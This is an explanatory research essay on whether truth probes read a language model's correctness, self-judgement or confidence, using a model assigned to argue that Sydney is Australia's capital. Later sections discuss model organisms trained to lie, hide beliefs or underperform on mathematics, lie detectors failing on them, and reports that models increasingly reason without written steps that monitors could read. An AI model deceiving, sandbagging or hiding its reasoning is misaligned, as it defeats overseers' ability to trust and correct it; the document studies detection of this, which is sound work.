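Suppose a model is told to argue that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a truth probe still gives Canberra the higher score. Canberra is the correct answer, the answer the model judges correct when asked separately, and probably the more predictable way to end the sentence. The probe could be tracking any of these properties. To separate them, researchers need questions on which a model misjudges its own answers, and text that is probable without being true.

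### Correct answers that a model rejects

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, had models answer each question eight times. Lu kept the questions with at least one correct and one wrong answer, then picked one of each at random. In a separate turn, the model had to say yes or no to "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" Lu kept a pair only if the probability of "yes" was at most 0.3 or at least 0.7 for both answers. This gives four types of answer, shown here with the counts for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics:

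| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | A: 2,139 | B: 168 |
| Answer is wrong | C: 1,719 | D: 588 |

The activations come from the last token of the answer, before the model has seen the question about its belief. If **μ**_A is the average activation for type A, and so on, Lu's three directions are

**w**_mix = **μ**_A − **μ**_D

**w**_judge = ½[(**μ**_A − **μ**_B) + (**μ**_C − **μ**_D)]

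**w**_correct = ½[(**μ**_A − **μ**_C) + (**μ**_B − **μ**_D)]

The self-judgement direction, **w**_judge, comes from comparing endorsed with rejected answers while holding correctness fixed. The correctness direction, **w**_correct, comes from comparing correct with wrong answers while holding self-judgement fixed. Their sum, **w**_mix, is roughly the direction a researcher gets from questions on which the model judges its answers well. An ordinary truth probe may therefore be a blend of the two.

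Types B and C show which part of the blend is stronger. A probe that tracks correctness should score B higher, because those answers are right, and a probe that tracks self-judgement should score C higher, because the model endorses them. Suppose correctness moves the activations by **c** in one direction or the other, and self-judgement by **j**. The average difference between C and B is then 2(**j** − **c**), and **w**_mix is 2(**j** + **c**), so C outscores B by

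4(|**j**|² − |**c**|²)

on average. This has the same form as the calculation for negated statements. The wrong answers score higher whenever self-judgement affects the activations more than correctness does.

Lu tested four instruction-tuned models on 5,549 mathematics problems and 17,856 questions about which actor played a character in a film. Filtering left 362 to 2,775 questions for each combination of model and subject, with 249 to 2,146 answers of types B and C. Lu fitted the directions on one subject and applied them unchanged to B and C answers from the other. The table gives the AUROCs with 95% intervals, averaged over layers between 40% and 80% of the way through each model.

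| Model | Fitted on, tested on | **w**_judge, for endorsed answers | **w**_correct, for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics, films | 0.750 (0.715–0.782) | 0.300 (0.263–0.339) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films, mathematics | 0.670 (0.629–0.708) | 0.368 (0.332–0.414) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics, films | 0.823 (0.796–0.848) | 0.222 (0.191–0.252) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films, mathematics | 0.572 (0.540–0.603) | 0.434 (0.400–0.471) |
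| Qwen2.5-14B | Mathematics, films | 0.708 (0.679–0.736) | 0.286 (0.259–0.321) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films, mathematics | 0.781 (0.753–0.802) | 0.215 (0.196–0.246) |
| OLMo-3-7B | Mathematics, films | 0.928 (0.899–0.950) | 0.167 (0.119–0.243) |
| OLMo-3-7B | Films, mathematics | 0.776 (0.726–0.821) | 0.441 (0.379–0.511) |

The self-judgement direction worked in every case. The correctness direction usually ranked wrong answers above correct ones, even though Lu built it to do the opposite. Even within a single subject, it beat chance only for Llama on mathematics, at 0.693.

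Lu also fitted a simpler control, a plain difference-of-means probe that used only the labels "correct" and "wrong". This control matters more for existing research because many researchers look for a truth direction this way. In all eight transfers, the probe tended to score wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected, with AUROCs for that ordering from 0.567 to 0.874. A probe trained on truth labels can therefore mostly follow the model's verdict, even if the researcher never asks the model for one.

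Lu also tested the directions on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, and from TruthfulQA. Lu wrote each candidate letter into the model's turn, so the model didn't choose its answers. This is closer to assigning an answer, although Lu didn't tell the model to argue for it. The self-judgement direction still ranked endorsed answers higher, with AUROCs from 0.544 to 0.823, while the correctness direction scored between 0.206 and 0.487.

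### Likelihood, length and the choice of questions

Lu measured the average log probability of the tokens in each response, because the probe might be detecting probability if the model endorses answers to which it assigns high probability. On the film questions, the correct answers that the model rejected were usually more probable than the wrong ones it endorsed, so a probe that followed probability would have ranked them in the opposite order. On mathematics, probability and self-judgement tended to agree. After Lu removed the part of each probe score that could be predicted from log probability and response length, the self-judgement direction's AUROC was still higher than the correctness direction's in all eight transfers, by 0.180 to 0.751.

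Matching B and C answers on total length also left a difference of at least 0.198. These controls make it unlikely that fluent or short answers explain the result. They do less to rule out an explanation based on another kind of confidence, which is how often the model would give the same answer if asked again. Average token probability measures this poorly, particularly for mathematics, where most tokens belong to the reasoning.

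The choice of questions limits the result more seriously. The model sometimes gets each question right and sometimes gets it wrong, and both verdicts had to be confident. For OLMo on mathematics, only 362 of 1,584 eligible pairs passed the confidence filter. Lu points out that the sample can't show how common B and C answers are in normal use. With no confidence requirement, the self-judgement direction still came out ahead in 228 of 280 combinations of model, transfer and layer, compared with 252 at the usual threshold.

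A model's confident verdict may also be unstable. Qwen2.5-14B rejected 1,314 of its 2,370 correct mathematics answers, which looks more like a bias towards answering no than careful checking. On the multiple-choice questions, Lu repeated the judgement with the letters X and Y in place of yes and no, and averaged over both ways of assigning them. With this change, the number of wrong MMLU answers that OLMo confidently endorsed rose from 128 to 857, while for Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 189 to 32. The main result still held, with the self-judgement direction doing better than the correctness direction in all 16 comparisons. But a single yes-or-no reply shouldn't be treated as the model's view, because it depends heavily on how the question is put.

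### Why an answer key is the wrong test of belief

A probe can work properly and still score 0.2 for correctness. Suppose a model estimates how likely each answer is to be right, and answers yes whenever the estimate exceeds one half. Type B then consists of correct answers with low estimates, and type C of wrong answers with high ones. A probe that read the estimate perfectly would rank every C answer above every B answer, so its AUROC for correctness would be exactly 0. On questions chosen because the model misjudges them, a probe that reads the model's estimate more accurately tends to score lower for correctness.

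Lu's regressions are consistent with this. When Lu compared answers of all four types to the same question, correct answers scored higher on the correctness direction with self-judgement held fixed. For Llama, with the direction fitted on mathematics and tested on films, being correct raised an answer's score by 0.42 standard deviations, and being endorsed raised it by 1.11. A graded estimate would explain why correctness has some effect beyond the yes-or-no verdict, because among the answers a model endorses, the correct ones would tend to have higher estimates.

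A probe can score higher on the usual benchmark, accuracy against an answer key, and still be a worse measure of what the model believes. Suppose a model judges 100 answers and is right about 80 of them. One probe copies the model's verdict every time, so it is 80% accurate. A second probe is 90% accurate, so it must contradict the model's verdict on at least 10 answers and could contradict it on as many as 30. The second probe is the better guide to which answers are correct, but anyone who wants to know what the model thinks should prefer the first.

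In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) make the same objection to how researchers label their data. People can check on a map that "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model may have learned otherwise or learned nothing about Bissau. A probe fitted to labels based on the map may then capture the researcher's labelling instead of anything the model represents.

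This means that a claim about what the model believes can't be established by high accuracy or refuted by moderate accuracy. Self-judgement may still not be the same thing as belief. Lu notes that the verdict might reflect familiarity, fluency or commitment to an answer already given.

### Probable text is not always true

Plausibility alone can't explain truth probes. Marks and Tegmark fitted probes on text that contained no facts and ended in either LLaMA-13B's most likely next token or its hundredth most likely, and these probes failed where truth and probability diverge.

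Plausibility plays a larger role in Marks and Tegmark's steering results. They added each direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish words and measured how far the model's verdict moved towards its usual verdict on true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-means direction fitted on likely text moved the verdict 70% of the way, compared with 85% for the direction fitted on statements about cities and their negations. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 68% and 81%. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the likely-text direction may work this well because truth and probability are strongly correlated (0.95) in the Spanish statements. If so, it should be much less effective on negated Spanish statements, which their main steering experiment didn't include.

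So a model can represent truth separately from probability, and both can influence what it says. A researcher who changes a debater's answer by steering along a supposed truth direction can't assume that the answer changed because of the model's representation of truth.

### When a probe and an answer disagree

The idea that models encode more knowledge than their answers show owes much to probes that answer questions more accurately than the models do. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the most probable answers of GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both now very old, with those of a linear probe on each model's final layer. For GPT-J, the probe raised accuracy from 84.1% to 88.6% on science exam questions and from 50.4% to 71.0% on factual claims written by crowdworkers, but only from 61.8% to 62.5% on yes–no questions from web searches.

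Liu and colleagues divided the disagreements by how confident the model and the probe were. They used "deception" only for cases in which the model was confidently wrong and the probe confidently right, and they kept the quotation marks because such cases don't show intent. These cases were common only among the crowdworkers' claims, where the probe also made many errors. Far more often, at least one of the two was unsure. Sometimes the model was confidently wrong while the probe leaned only slightly towards the right answer. In other cases, the model and the probe did well on different questions, and averaging their probabilities raised GPT-J's accuracy on the science questions to 90.5%.

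Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probe's advantage to better calibration. Answers are well calibrated if those given 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Poor calibration can lower accuracy even when no knowledge is hidden. Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 0.9 for every true claim and 0.7 for every false one. It ranks every true claim above every false one, but it calls them all true and so gets half of them wrong if they are evenly split. A probe fitted with labels can learn to put the cut-off at 0.8. GPT-J's 50.4% on the crowdworkers' claims could have a similar cause, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt might have changed the result.

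The labels also give the probe extra training. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on true question–answer pairs, the model's answers were more accurate than the original model's probe on two of the three datasets, by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points.

Newer models show a similar gap in calibration. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) used 10,000 trivia questions to fit a probe that predicts whether a reasoning model's answer will be correct from its activations just before the answer. On new trivia questions, Qwen3-14B's stated confidence was off by 17.8 percentage points on average, and the probe by 1.5. On a much harder set, where the model answered only 6.6% correctly, the errors were 66.1 points for stated confidence and 7.5 for the probe. Low error on the harder set doesn't show that the probe can tell right answers from wrong ones, because a probe that gave every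 answer a 6.6% chance of being correct would be perfectly calibrated there.

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, examined whether models represent confidence and correctness separately. They sorted multiple-choice answers by correctness and by how evenly the model spread its probability over the four options. They then looked for sparse autoencoder features that were more active when the model was unsure, when it was wrong, or both. In Llama-3.1-8B they found 700 features linked only to uncertainty, 255 only to error and 102 to both.

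Removing the features linked only to error barely changed accuracy (−0.03 percentage points on average), while removing a single uncertainty feature could lower it by as much as 10 points. Three features linked to both error and uncertainty predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of about 0.79. The signals that best predict errors may therefore also reflect doubt, which makes confidence a serious alternative explanation for what a correctness probe detects.

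The categories are less reliable than they appear from the counts. Patel and colleagues compared only the most and least certain quarters of the questions. When they split the questions at the median instead, just 7.5% of Llama's error-only features stayed in that category, and most of the others were linked to uncertainty too.

Different measures of confidence can also diverge during a conversation. Tran recorded four of them for Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions, before and after a user insisted on a wrong answer. The table gives each measure's AUROC for telling the model's correct answers from its wrong ones.

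| Measure | First answer | After the user pushes a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence the model states | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| Frozen probe for correctness | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| Self-judgement, as a probability | 0.852 | 0.862 |

The probe and the self-judgement worked equally well at first, but only the self-judgement still worked after the user pushed back. When the model gave up a correct answer for a wrong one, the probability it assigned to its current answer being true fell by 0.845 on average. It gave the user's answer but rejected it when asked directly. This result comes from one model, and Tran's other findings about the probe often did not hold for different models. Still, it suggests that Lu's result may not hold in a debate, because a probe that matches self-judgement on neutral questions may stop matching it once somebody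 has argued for the wrong answer.

### A direction that sets how far to trust memory

One reason to expect truth and confidence to be hard to separate comes from Ravfogel and colleagues' explanation of truth directions, which assumes that true statements tend to occur together. They checked this assumption in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly having happened or certainly not having happened. The annotators marked about 2.1% of the events as not having happened. If these events were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be marked this way 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.090%, about twice as high.

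Their artificial data make the benefit exact. Each example has a subject and its attribute, such as a country and its capital, followed by a second subject and attribute. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that works out from the first pair which kind of example it is reading can save up to

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits when predicting the last attribute, if there are many possible attributes. This is 1 bit when half the examples are true and only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Models trained on the 99% version still learned the distinction, but only after about 7,500 batches, compared with 1,000 for memorising the facts.

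In the one-layer model, the truth of the first statement affects confidence through vector length. A correct first attribute partly cancels what the model retrieved from memory for that subject, so the combined vector is shorter than it would be with a wrong attribute. The model then scales every vector to the same length, which reduces the components of a longer vector more. Suppose the memory of the second subject's attribute has length 1, and the rest of the vector, at right angles to it, has length 1 after a true statement and 3 after a false one. Scaling reduces the memory's strength to 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 in the first case and 1/√10 ≈ 0.32 in the second. The model is therefore more confident in the memorised attribute when the first statement is true.

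In this small model, the truth direction and the setting for confidence come from the same computation. Ravfogel and colleagues found a comparable effect in Llama-3-8B, using sentences about which languages people speak. The correct ending was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones, and pushing the activations towards "true" raised its probability again. They don't claim that large models use the same mechanism. In their data, they define the true attribute as the one that appears most often with a subject, so this account can't separate what is true from what training text usually asserts.

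A debater arguing for Sydney fills its context with false statements. If a large model responds to them as the small one does, it should rely less on its memory of the capital, and the gap between Canberra and Sydney should shrink even if the model hasn't adopted any view about Sydney. But in the small model, a false statement only removes the correct answer's lead over its closest competitor, without putting a chosen wrong answer ahead. The reversals that Lampinen and colleagues saw in long conversations therefore need further explanation, such as the role or the answer that the conversation calls for.

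### Reading a low score on the defended answer

Suppose the probe gives a low score to "The capital of Australia is Sydney" while the model is arguing for it. The low score could mean that the model represents the claim as false, but it could also reflect uncertainty, or wording unusual enough to distort the probe's reading.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad show why a two-way probe handles doubt badly. On their definition, a model treats a statement as true if it has enough support for it, as false if it has enough support for the opposite, and as neither if it has too little support for both. A probe fitted only on true and false statements has no category for the third kind. Even a score of 0.5 is ambiguous, because the model may be unsure or the probe may work poorly on that kind of text.

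They therefore fitted separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither", combined them, and found a distinct signal for "neither" across 16 models. Their examples include "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", where both names are invented. Invented names guarantee that the model lacks the fact, but the probe may partly detect strange names. It might not detect ordinary doubt about whether Canberra or Sydney is the capital of Australia, because both names are familiar.

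Unusual wording alone can make probes worse at separating true statements from false ones. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) rewrote true and false statements with typing errors, in the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, or in French and Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its *perplexity*, which is high when a model predicts the words poorly. For Llama 3.1 8B, probes separated simple true and false statements with an AUROC of at least 0.96 in the original wording, and did steadily worse as perplexity rose. The researchers refitted the probes on the altered statements, so the decline was not caused by training them only on normal text. It also occurred on questions that the model answered correctly.

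Asking the model for its verdict wouldn't have avoided the problem. Verdicts read from the model's output deteriorated faster than the probes did.

One score can't separate these possibilities, but four short statements go a long way. The researcher appends each of them to a copy of the transcript: the capital of Australia is Canberra, is Sydney, is not Canberra, is not Sydney. This gives two gaps:

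plain gap = score(Canberra) − score(Sydney)

negated gap = score(not Canberra) − score(not Sydney)

If the probe responds to truth, the word "not" reverses the gap. If it responds only to how closely "Canberra" and "capital of Australia" go together, the gap stays as it was. So

truth part = (plain gap − negated gap) / 2

association part = (plain gap + negated gap) / 2

If the plain gap is 3 and the negated gap is −1, the truth part is 2 and the association part is 1. This calculation assumes that negation leaves the size of both parts unchanged, which is only roughly right, and the gaps must be measured at a layer where the model has already processed the "not". In Bürger and colleagues' account of negation, the direction that reverses for negated statements contributes equally to both gaps, so it is correctly counted in the association part.

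The researcher then repeats the measurement with other wordings, including the debater's own. If the debater called Sydney "the true seat of the nation", the researcher must also test the same phrase about Canberra.

| Why Sydney scores low | Truth part in plain wording | Truth part in the debater's wording | Model's neutral answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model judges it false | Clearly positive | Usually positive, perhaps smaller | Canberra nearly every time |
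| The model is unsure | Near zero | Near zero | Vary between attempts |
| The wording is unusual | Clearly positive | Near zero | Canberra nearly every time |

If a copy of the model that hasn't read the debate firmly answers Canberra when asked neutrally, but the truth part is near zero even in plain wording, neither prior uncertainty nor odd phrasing explains the result well. The debate may have weakened the model's reliance on its memory, or the probe may not work on text that follows an argument. Testing the probe on unrelated true and false statements at the same point would help to decide between these explanations, since a probe that still separates true from false there hasn't failed altogether.

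Testing whether a probe follows the truth or the model's judgement still requires a question on which the model, when asked neutrally, confidently endorses the wrong answer and rejects the correct one. If a debater then has to defend the correct answer and the probe scores that answer lower than the wrong one, the probe is following the model's judgement rather than the truth or the assignment.

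## When readable information counts as the model's belief

Even a probe that follows a model's self-judgement may show only that the activations contain some information, not that the model uses it. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions that such information should meet before anyone calls it a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. All four come in degrees, and the better a representation meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as a belief.

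### Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use

*Accuracy* means that the representation is mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein want beliefs to help explain why a model performs well, and mostly false beliefs wouldn't. They compare identifying a model's beliefs to interpreting a stranger's language, where it makes sense to start with remarks about the rain rather than monetary policy. The test statements therefore have to be settled facts, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to check online. This overlap explains how the probes in their earlier experiments could do well on plain facts and fail on negated ones.

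*Coherence* means that the verdicts are consistent with each other. A model that strongly believes Paris is in France should strongly disbelieve that it isn't, and "the cup is to the right of the dog" should score the same as "the dog is to the left of the cup". The representation should also cover statements joined by "and" or "or". A researcher can check coherence without knowing which statements are true, but many properties besides truth would pass the check, as they do with CCS.

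*Uniformity* means that one decoding rule works across subjects. A direction that marked true statements about cities but false statements about numbers would fail this requirement, even if it separated true from false perfectly within each subject, because a reader would need two rules. Herrmann and Levinstein call the requirement pragmatic. A model might track truth in a different way for each subject, but nobody could then read its beliefs on a new one. They took the different directions that Marks and Tegmark found for affirmative and negated statements as weak evidence against uniformity. Ying and colleagues have since found general directions alongside specific ones, so uniformity depends partly on which directions a probe picks up.

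A model *uses* a representation if it draws on it, as an agent draws on a belief, when working out what to say. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false makes it recommend a newspaper instead, that is evidence of use. The difficulty is that a belief's effect on what the model says depends on the model's goal. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a deceiver as much as a truth-teller, though the two behave very differently. A debater that knows Australia's capital is Canberra but has to argue for another city might use this knowledge only to avoid mentioning Parliament House.

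Jayabahu's probe fitted on both allies and rivals meets only some of these conditions. It scored perfectly on rival trials, which is evidence of accuracy and a narrow kind of uniformity. There is little evidence of use, because steering along the probe's direction had almost no effect on the main Gemma policy. Coherence is untested because the game contained no negated or combined statements.

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four criteria to language models. They fitted linear probes, with controls, to the main activation vectors and to the outputs of individual attention heads.

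| Criterion | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Probes that separate true from false statements | Strong in large models |
| Coherence | Calibrated probes, and probes tested across datasets | Moderate |
| Uniformity | Probes trained on diverse data | Truth directions consistent across domains |
| Use | Steering along the probes' directions | Reliably changes what the model does |

The results were most encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that, on some standard philosophical accounts, language models can hold attitudes such as belief. One of these accounts is minimal functionalism, which roughly identifies a belief by the role it plays in a system.

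The steering result adds the most evidence, because it shows more than that a probe can decode something. But a direction can change a model's behaviour without changing it in the way a belief would. Marks and Tegmark's direction for likely text also changed a model's verdicts, and nobody would call that direction a belief. The uniformity result, like Herrmann and Levinstein's definition, covers only subject matter. A direction could work equally well for cities and chemistry and still reverse once the model has argued for the wrong city, so a claim about debaters requires a direction that also keeps its meaning across roles.

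### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many accounts of belief don't require an internal representation. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes two of them. A narrow form of *dispositionalism* holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act in certain ways. *Interpretationism* emphasizes an observer who explains those actions by ascribing beliefs and desires. On both accounts, someone can have the relevant evidence without knowing anything about the believer's internal structure. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) points out that ascribing beliefs and intentions is an efficient way to predict what a system will do, including in situations that haven't arisen. It concedes that this is a stark and perhaps counterintuitive picture of belief.

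On this account, if a model has a belief about a question, a single number for the belief's strength should predict the model's responses to many different requests. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this prediction on nine models in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, using 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment came out. For each case, they asked for 16 responses, including a probability, ratings and yes-or-no decisions.

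Let z be the strength of the belief, between 0 and 1, and p the probability that the model takes some action, such as voting to eliminate a player. Smolin and Wilder assume that

log[p/(1 − p)] = α + β log[z/(1 − z)], with β > 0

where each decision has its own α and β. If α is 1.39 and β is 2, the model votes to eliminate the player 20% of the time when z is 0.2, half the time when z is one third, and 80% of the time when z is 0.5. The restriction to such a simple curve is important. With a flexible enough formula, one number could encode any behaviour, and a good fit would mean nothing.

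The researchers estimated z from some responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put a pair of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, and adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve them. Weaker models were much less predictable, and their choices depended more on wording. For example, a bet that wins two points or loses one calls for the same choice as an instruction to act whenever the probability exceeds one third, but weaker models often acted only at higher confidence when the request involved a bet.

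These results weaken Herrmann and Levinstein's main reason for looking inside models. They argued in 2024 that an observer can learn little from a language model's behaviour, because nobody can pay it for a winning bet and it does little except produce text. Capable models now treat hypothetical bets fairly consistently. They also act far more. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) describe systems that carry out long, multi-step tasks as agents. But Smolin and Wilder's Werewolf questions always cast the model as a player who isn't the werewolf, so they don't show whether one belief would predict the responses of a model with a reason to mislead.

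### What each view implies for an advocate

An interpretationist ascribes beliefs and desires together, so a debater's speeches are nearly useless as evidence of what it believes. A long argument that Sydney is Australia's capital fits a model that believes this and wants to inform the judge equally as well as one that believes the capital is Canberra and wants to win. Behaviour that the assignment doesn't dictate could help distinguish the two. Suppose the debater also has to book the judge a flight to the seat of the federal parliament. Booking Canberra would favour the view that it believes in Canberra and argued to win, while booking Sydney would suggest either that it believes its own argument or that it keeps to its assigned role when it acts as well as when it speaks.

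For Herrmann and Levinstein, the booking would matter as a sign of use, but the researcher would still want to find the representation behind it. The two views come apart when the internal and behavioural evidence don't match:

| Evidence about a debater arguing for Sydney | Internal criteria | Behavioural view |
|---|---|---|
| A probe favours Canberra, but the model's choices don't depend on what it reads | Accurate but unused, so a poor candidate for belief | No reason to ascribe belief in Canberra |
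| No single probe works, but the model's choices outside its speeches all fit Canberra | Tracks the truth in some sense, without one belief-like representation | Believes the capital is Canberra |
| A probe favours Canberra, and the model's choices depend on what it reads | A good candidate for belief | Believes the capital is Canberra |

The top row matters most for truth probes. If a probe gave Canberra a high score but the information it read had no effect on anything the model does, the score would be weak evidence of belief on either view, although an overseer might still find the information valuable.

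It is also unclear *whose* belief is in question. Smolin and Wilder list the candidates as the trained model, one instance of it with a particular text in its context, and the model while it adopts a persona. An interpretationist could say that the advocate believes Australia's capital is Sydney while the underlying model believes it is Canberra. Models also differed in how firmly they stood by the claims of the historical characters they played.

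A similar distinction applies to goals. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that a prompt can assign an objective to a character without that objective becoming the model's own. By that argument, if a model is told to argue that Sydney is Australia's capital and does so, its answer is poor evidence that the model itself meant to deceive anyone, even if it knew the capital was Canberra.

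### What a neutral question establishes

A researcher who wants to test a probe has to establish the model's belief some other way, usually by asking the question neutrally. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) did this in *Did you lie?* to build a set of about 5,000 samples from trivia questions. They paired each question with one system prompt that encouraged honesty and another that encouraged lying, and kept only the questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

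A neutral question can show that a model has stored an answer and can retrieve it, but not that the model retrieves it while arguing for the other side. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) distinguishes *dispositional* representations, which a model stores in its weights, from *occurrent* ones, which appear in its activations in response to a prompt. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital with no side to defend. To infer that it is arguing against what it believes when it defends Sydney, we must assume that the belief is present in both conversations.

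*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports that a model's stored and active beliefs can conflict. Some models gave wrong answers that they identified as wrong when asked a separate verification question. Probes for internal belief, trained to predict factual correctness, couldn't distinguish the models' right answers from their wrong ones while the models were producing them. However, the probes' scores helped predict whether a model would later retract its answer. Steering a model towards believing its answer also made retraction less likely, so the probes were measuring something that affected behaviour. The paper studied the models' own mistakes rather than assigned answers. A debater's prompt names both candidate answers, which should make the right one easier to retrieve.

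The model's belief may also have changed. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that a role-playing prompt could lead a model to sincerely adopt the false belief, in which case its answer wouldn't be a lie by their definition. Geng and colleagues found that stated positions changed after debates, and a model's own reasoning can change them too. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A neutral copy of the model, with its own reasoning or none, may therefore hold a different view from the copy that is arguing.

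### Why models trained to lie may hold no contrary belief

The problem is worse when the false statements come from training. Researchers often test lie detectors on *model organisms*, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model trained to say that the sky is green. That model is lying only if it still believes otherwise when it says so. Training might instead have convinced it that the sky is green, or taught it to produce "green" as a reflex, with no internal sense of asserting something false.

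Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence of contrary beliefs. For three families, the original researchers had verified only the behaviour, for example that a model did badly on a test unless the prompt contained a password. In another family, training was meant to make a model treat the user as a woman while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. When Cooney and colleagues gave that model new tasks, it assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

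This makes earlier results hard to interpret, as a short calculation shows. Suppose a fraction f of the statements labelled as lies are sincere, and all the honest statements have the right label. A perfect lie detector would pass the sincere ones, so it would flag only 1 − f of the supposed lies. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of the shares of lies and of honest statements that it classifies correctly, would be

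[(1 − f) + 1] / 2 = 1 − f/2

When f is 0.3, a perfect detector scores 0.85. If none of the models believed otherwise, f is 1 and the detector scores 0.5, the same as guessing. A detector that responded only to the trained behaviour could score 1.0 on the same data without detecting any beliefs.

To get better labels, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 organisms from two Qwen models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They described a hidden behaviour in a system prompt and collected the model's reasoning and answers on about 2,000 questions. Another model made small edits for consistency, and they then trained the original model on the results without the system prompt. They discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. When asked to translate a sentence into French, one organism writes in its reasoning that the user is female and uses the feminine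 "allée" and "contente" in its translation. When asked directly about the user's gender, it writes in its reasoning that it should deny knowing, then does so in its answer.

The organisms had learned from written reasoning, so they might just have been repeating a pattern. Cooney and colleagues therefore tested some of them on new tasks where the belief was relevant but the question didn't ask about it. The organisms with a belief about gender acted on it in 60% of cases for the older Qwen model and 78% for the newer one. Models trained to underperform at mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new mathematics questions. These results are good evidence that the beliefs extend beyond the training examples, although Cooney and colleagues call the evidence probabilistic.

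They then tested two activation probes for lying and a classifier based on the model's answers to unrelated questions. The detectors' median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on the verified cases.

### Verification favours lies that something can already detect

To show that a statement is a lie, a researcher has to show that the model believes the opposite, which is already a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge this circularity. A test set with verified beliefs can contain only lies that some method has exposed, and the lies that matter most may be ones that no method exposes. In their own results, a separate AI model that read the organisms' reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, which they attribute partly to having selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

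Written reasoning is at least a separate source of evidence for testing a truth probe, but relying on it can limit the test to easier cases. Suppose debaters who know the right answer make 100 false arguments, and their written reasoning mentions the right answer in 60 of those cases. If the probe favours the right answer in 54 of those 60 cases but only 16 of the other 40, it scores 90% on the 60 and 70% overall. A researcher who needs the written reasoning to confirm that a debater knew the right answer can measure only the 90%.

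Cooney and colleagues divide the evidence for a belief into three kinds, and don't claim that any single technique is sufficient:

- *Behavioural evidence* includes what the model says or does in other contexts. The researcher might also put a few words at the start of its reply, such as "The answer is", and let the model continue. Cooney and colleagues warn that supplying part of the answer could change the belief instead of revealing it.
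- *Internal evidence* comes from the activations, so it risks using one probe to validate another.
- *Instillation evidence* comes from how the model acquired the belief. A widely known fact has probably survived from its original training, and a model has probably taken in a plausible fact from its prompt.

Instillation evidence is useful for judging what debaters believe because it doesn't depend on what the model says or what its activations contain. It is strong for facts like the capital of Australia. In debates about stories, the relevant passage in the debater's prompt provides similar evidence. But this evidence establishes only that the model has had access to the answer. Like the neutral question, it doesn't show that the belief is active during the debate or that the debate left it unchanged.

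Written reasoning is becoming a less reliable check, although it seemed to avoid this weakness because the model produces it in the same conversation as the lie. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, and Taylor and colleagues' accompanying technical report adds that some are weakening faster than they had expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's work, says that without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Under the same condition, the earlier models in the test could only solve problems that would take up to about six minutes.

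*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) links this ability to better base models, which predict text more accurately before any further training. If they are right, the ability will probably keep growing. Recalling a capital city never needed written steps, so the absence of "Canberra" from a debater's reasoning is weak evidence about whether the model had it in mind. On harder questions, a mention of the right answer is still good evidence that the model had it in mind, but the lack of a mention is becoming weaker evidence that it didn't.

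### Asking the model afterwards

A researcher could also wait until the debate is over and ask the model what it had believed. Shkolnikov objects to this method, starting with a guessing game in which a user tells a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 secretly and reply only "DONE". Several turns later, the user asks for the number, and the model says 7. This doesn't show that the model had already chosen 7, because it computes its answer from the whole context, which now includes the new question.

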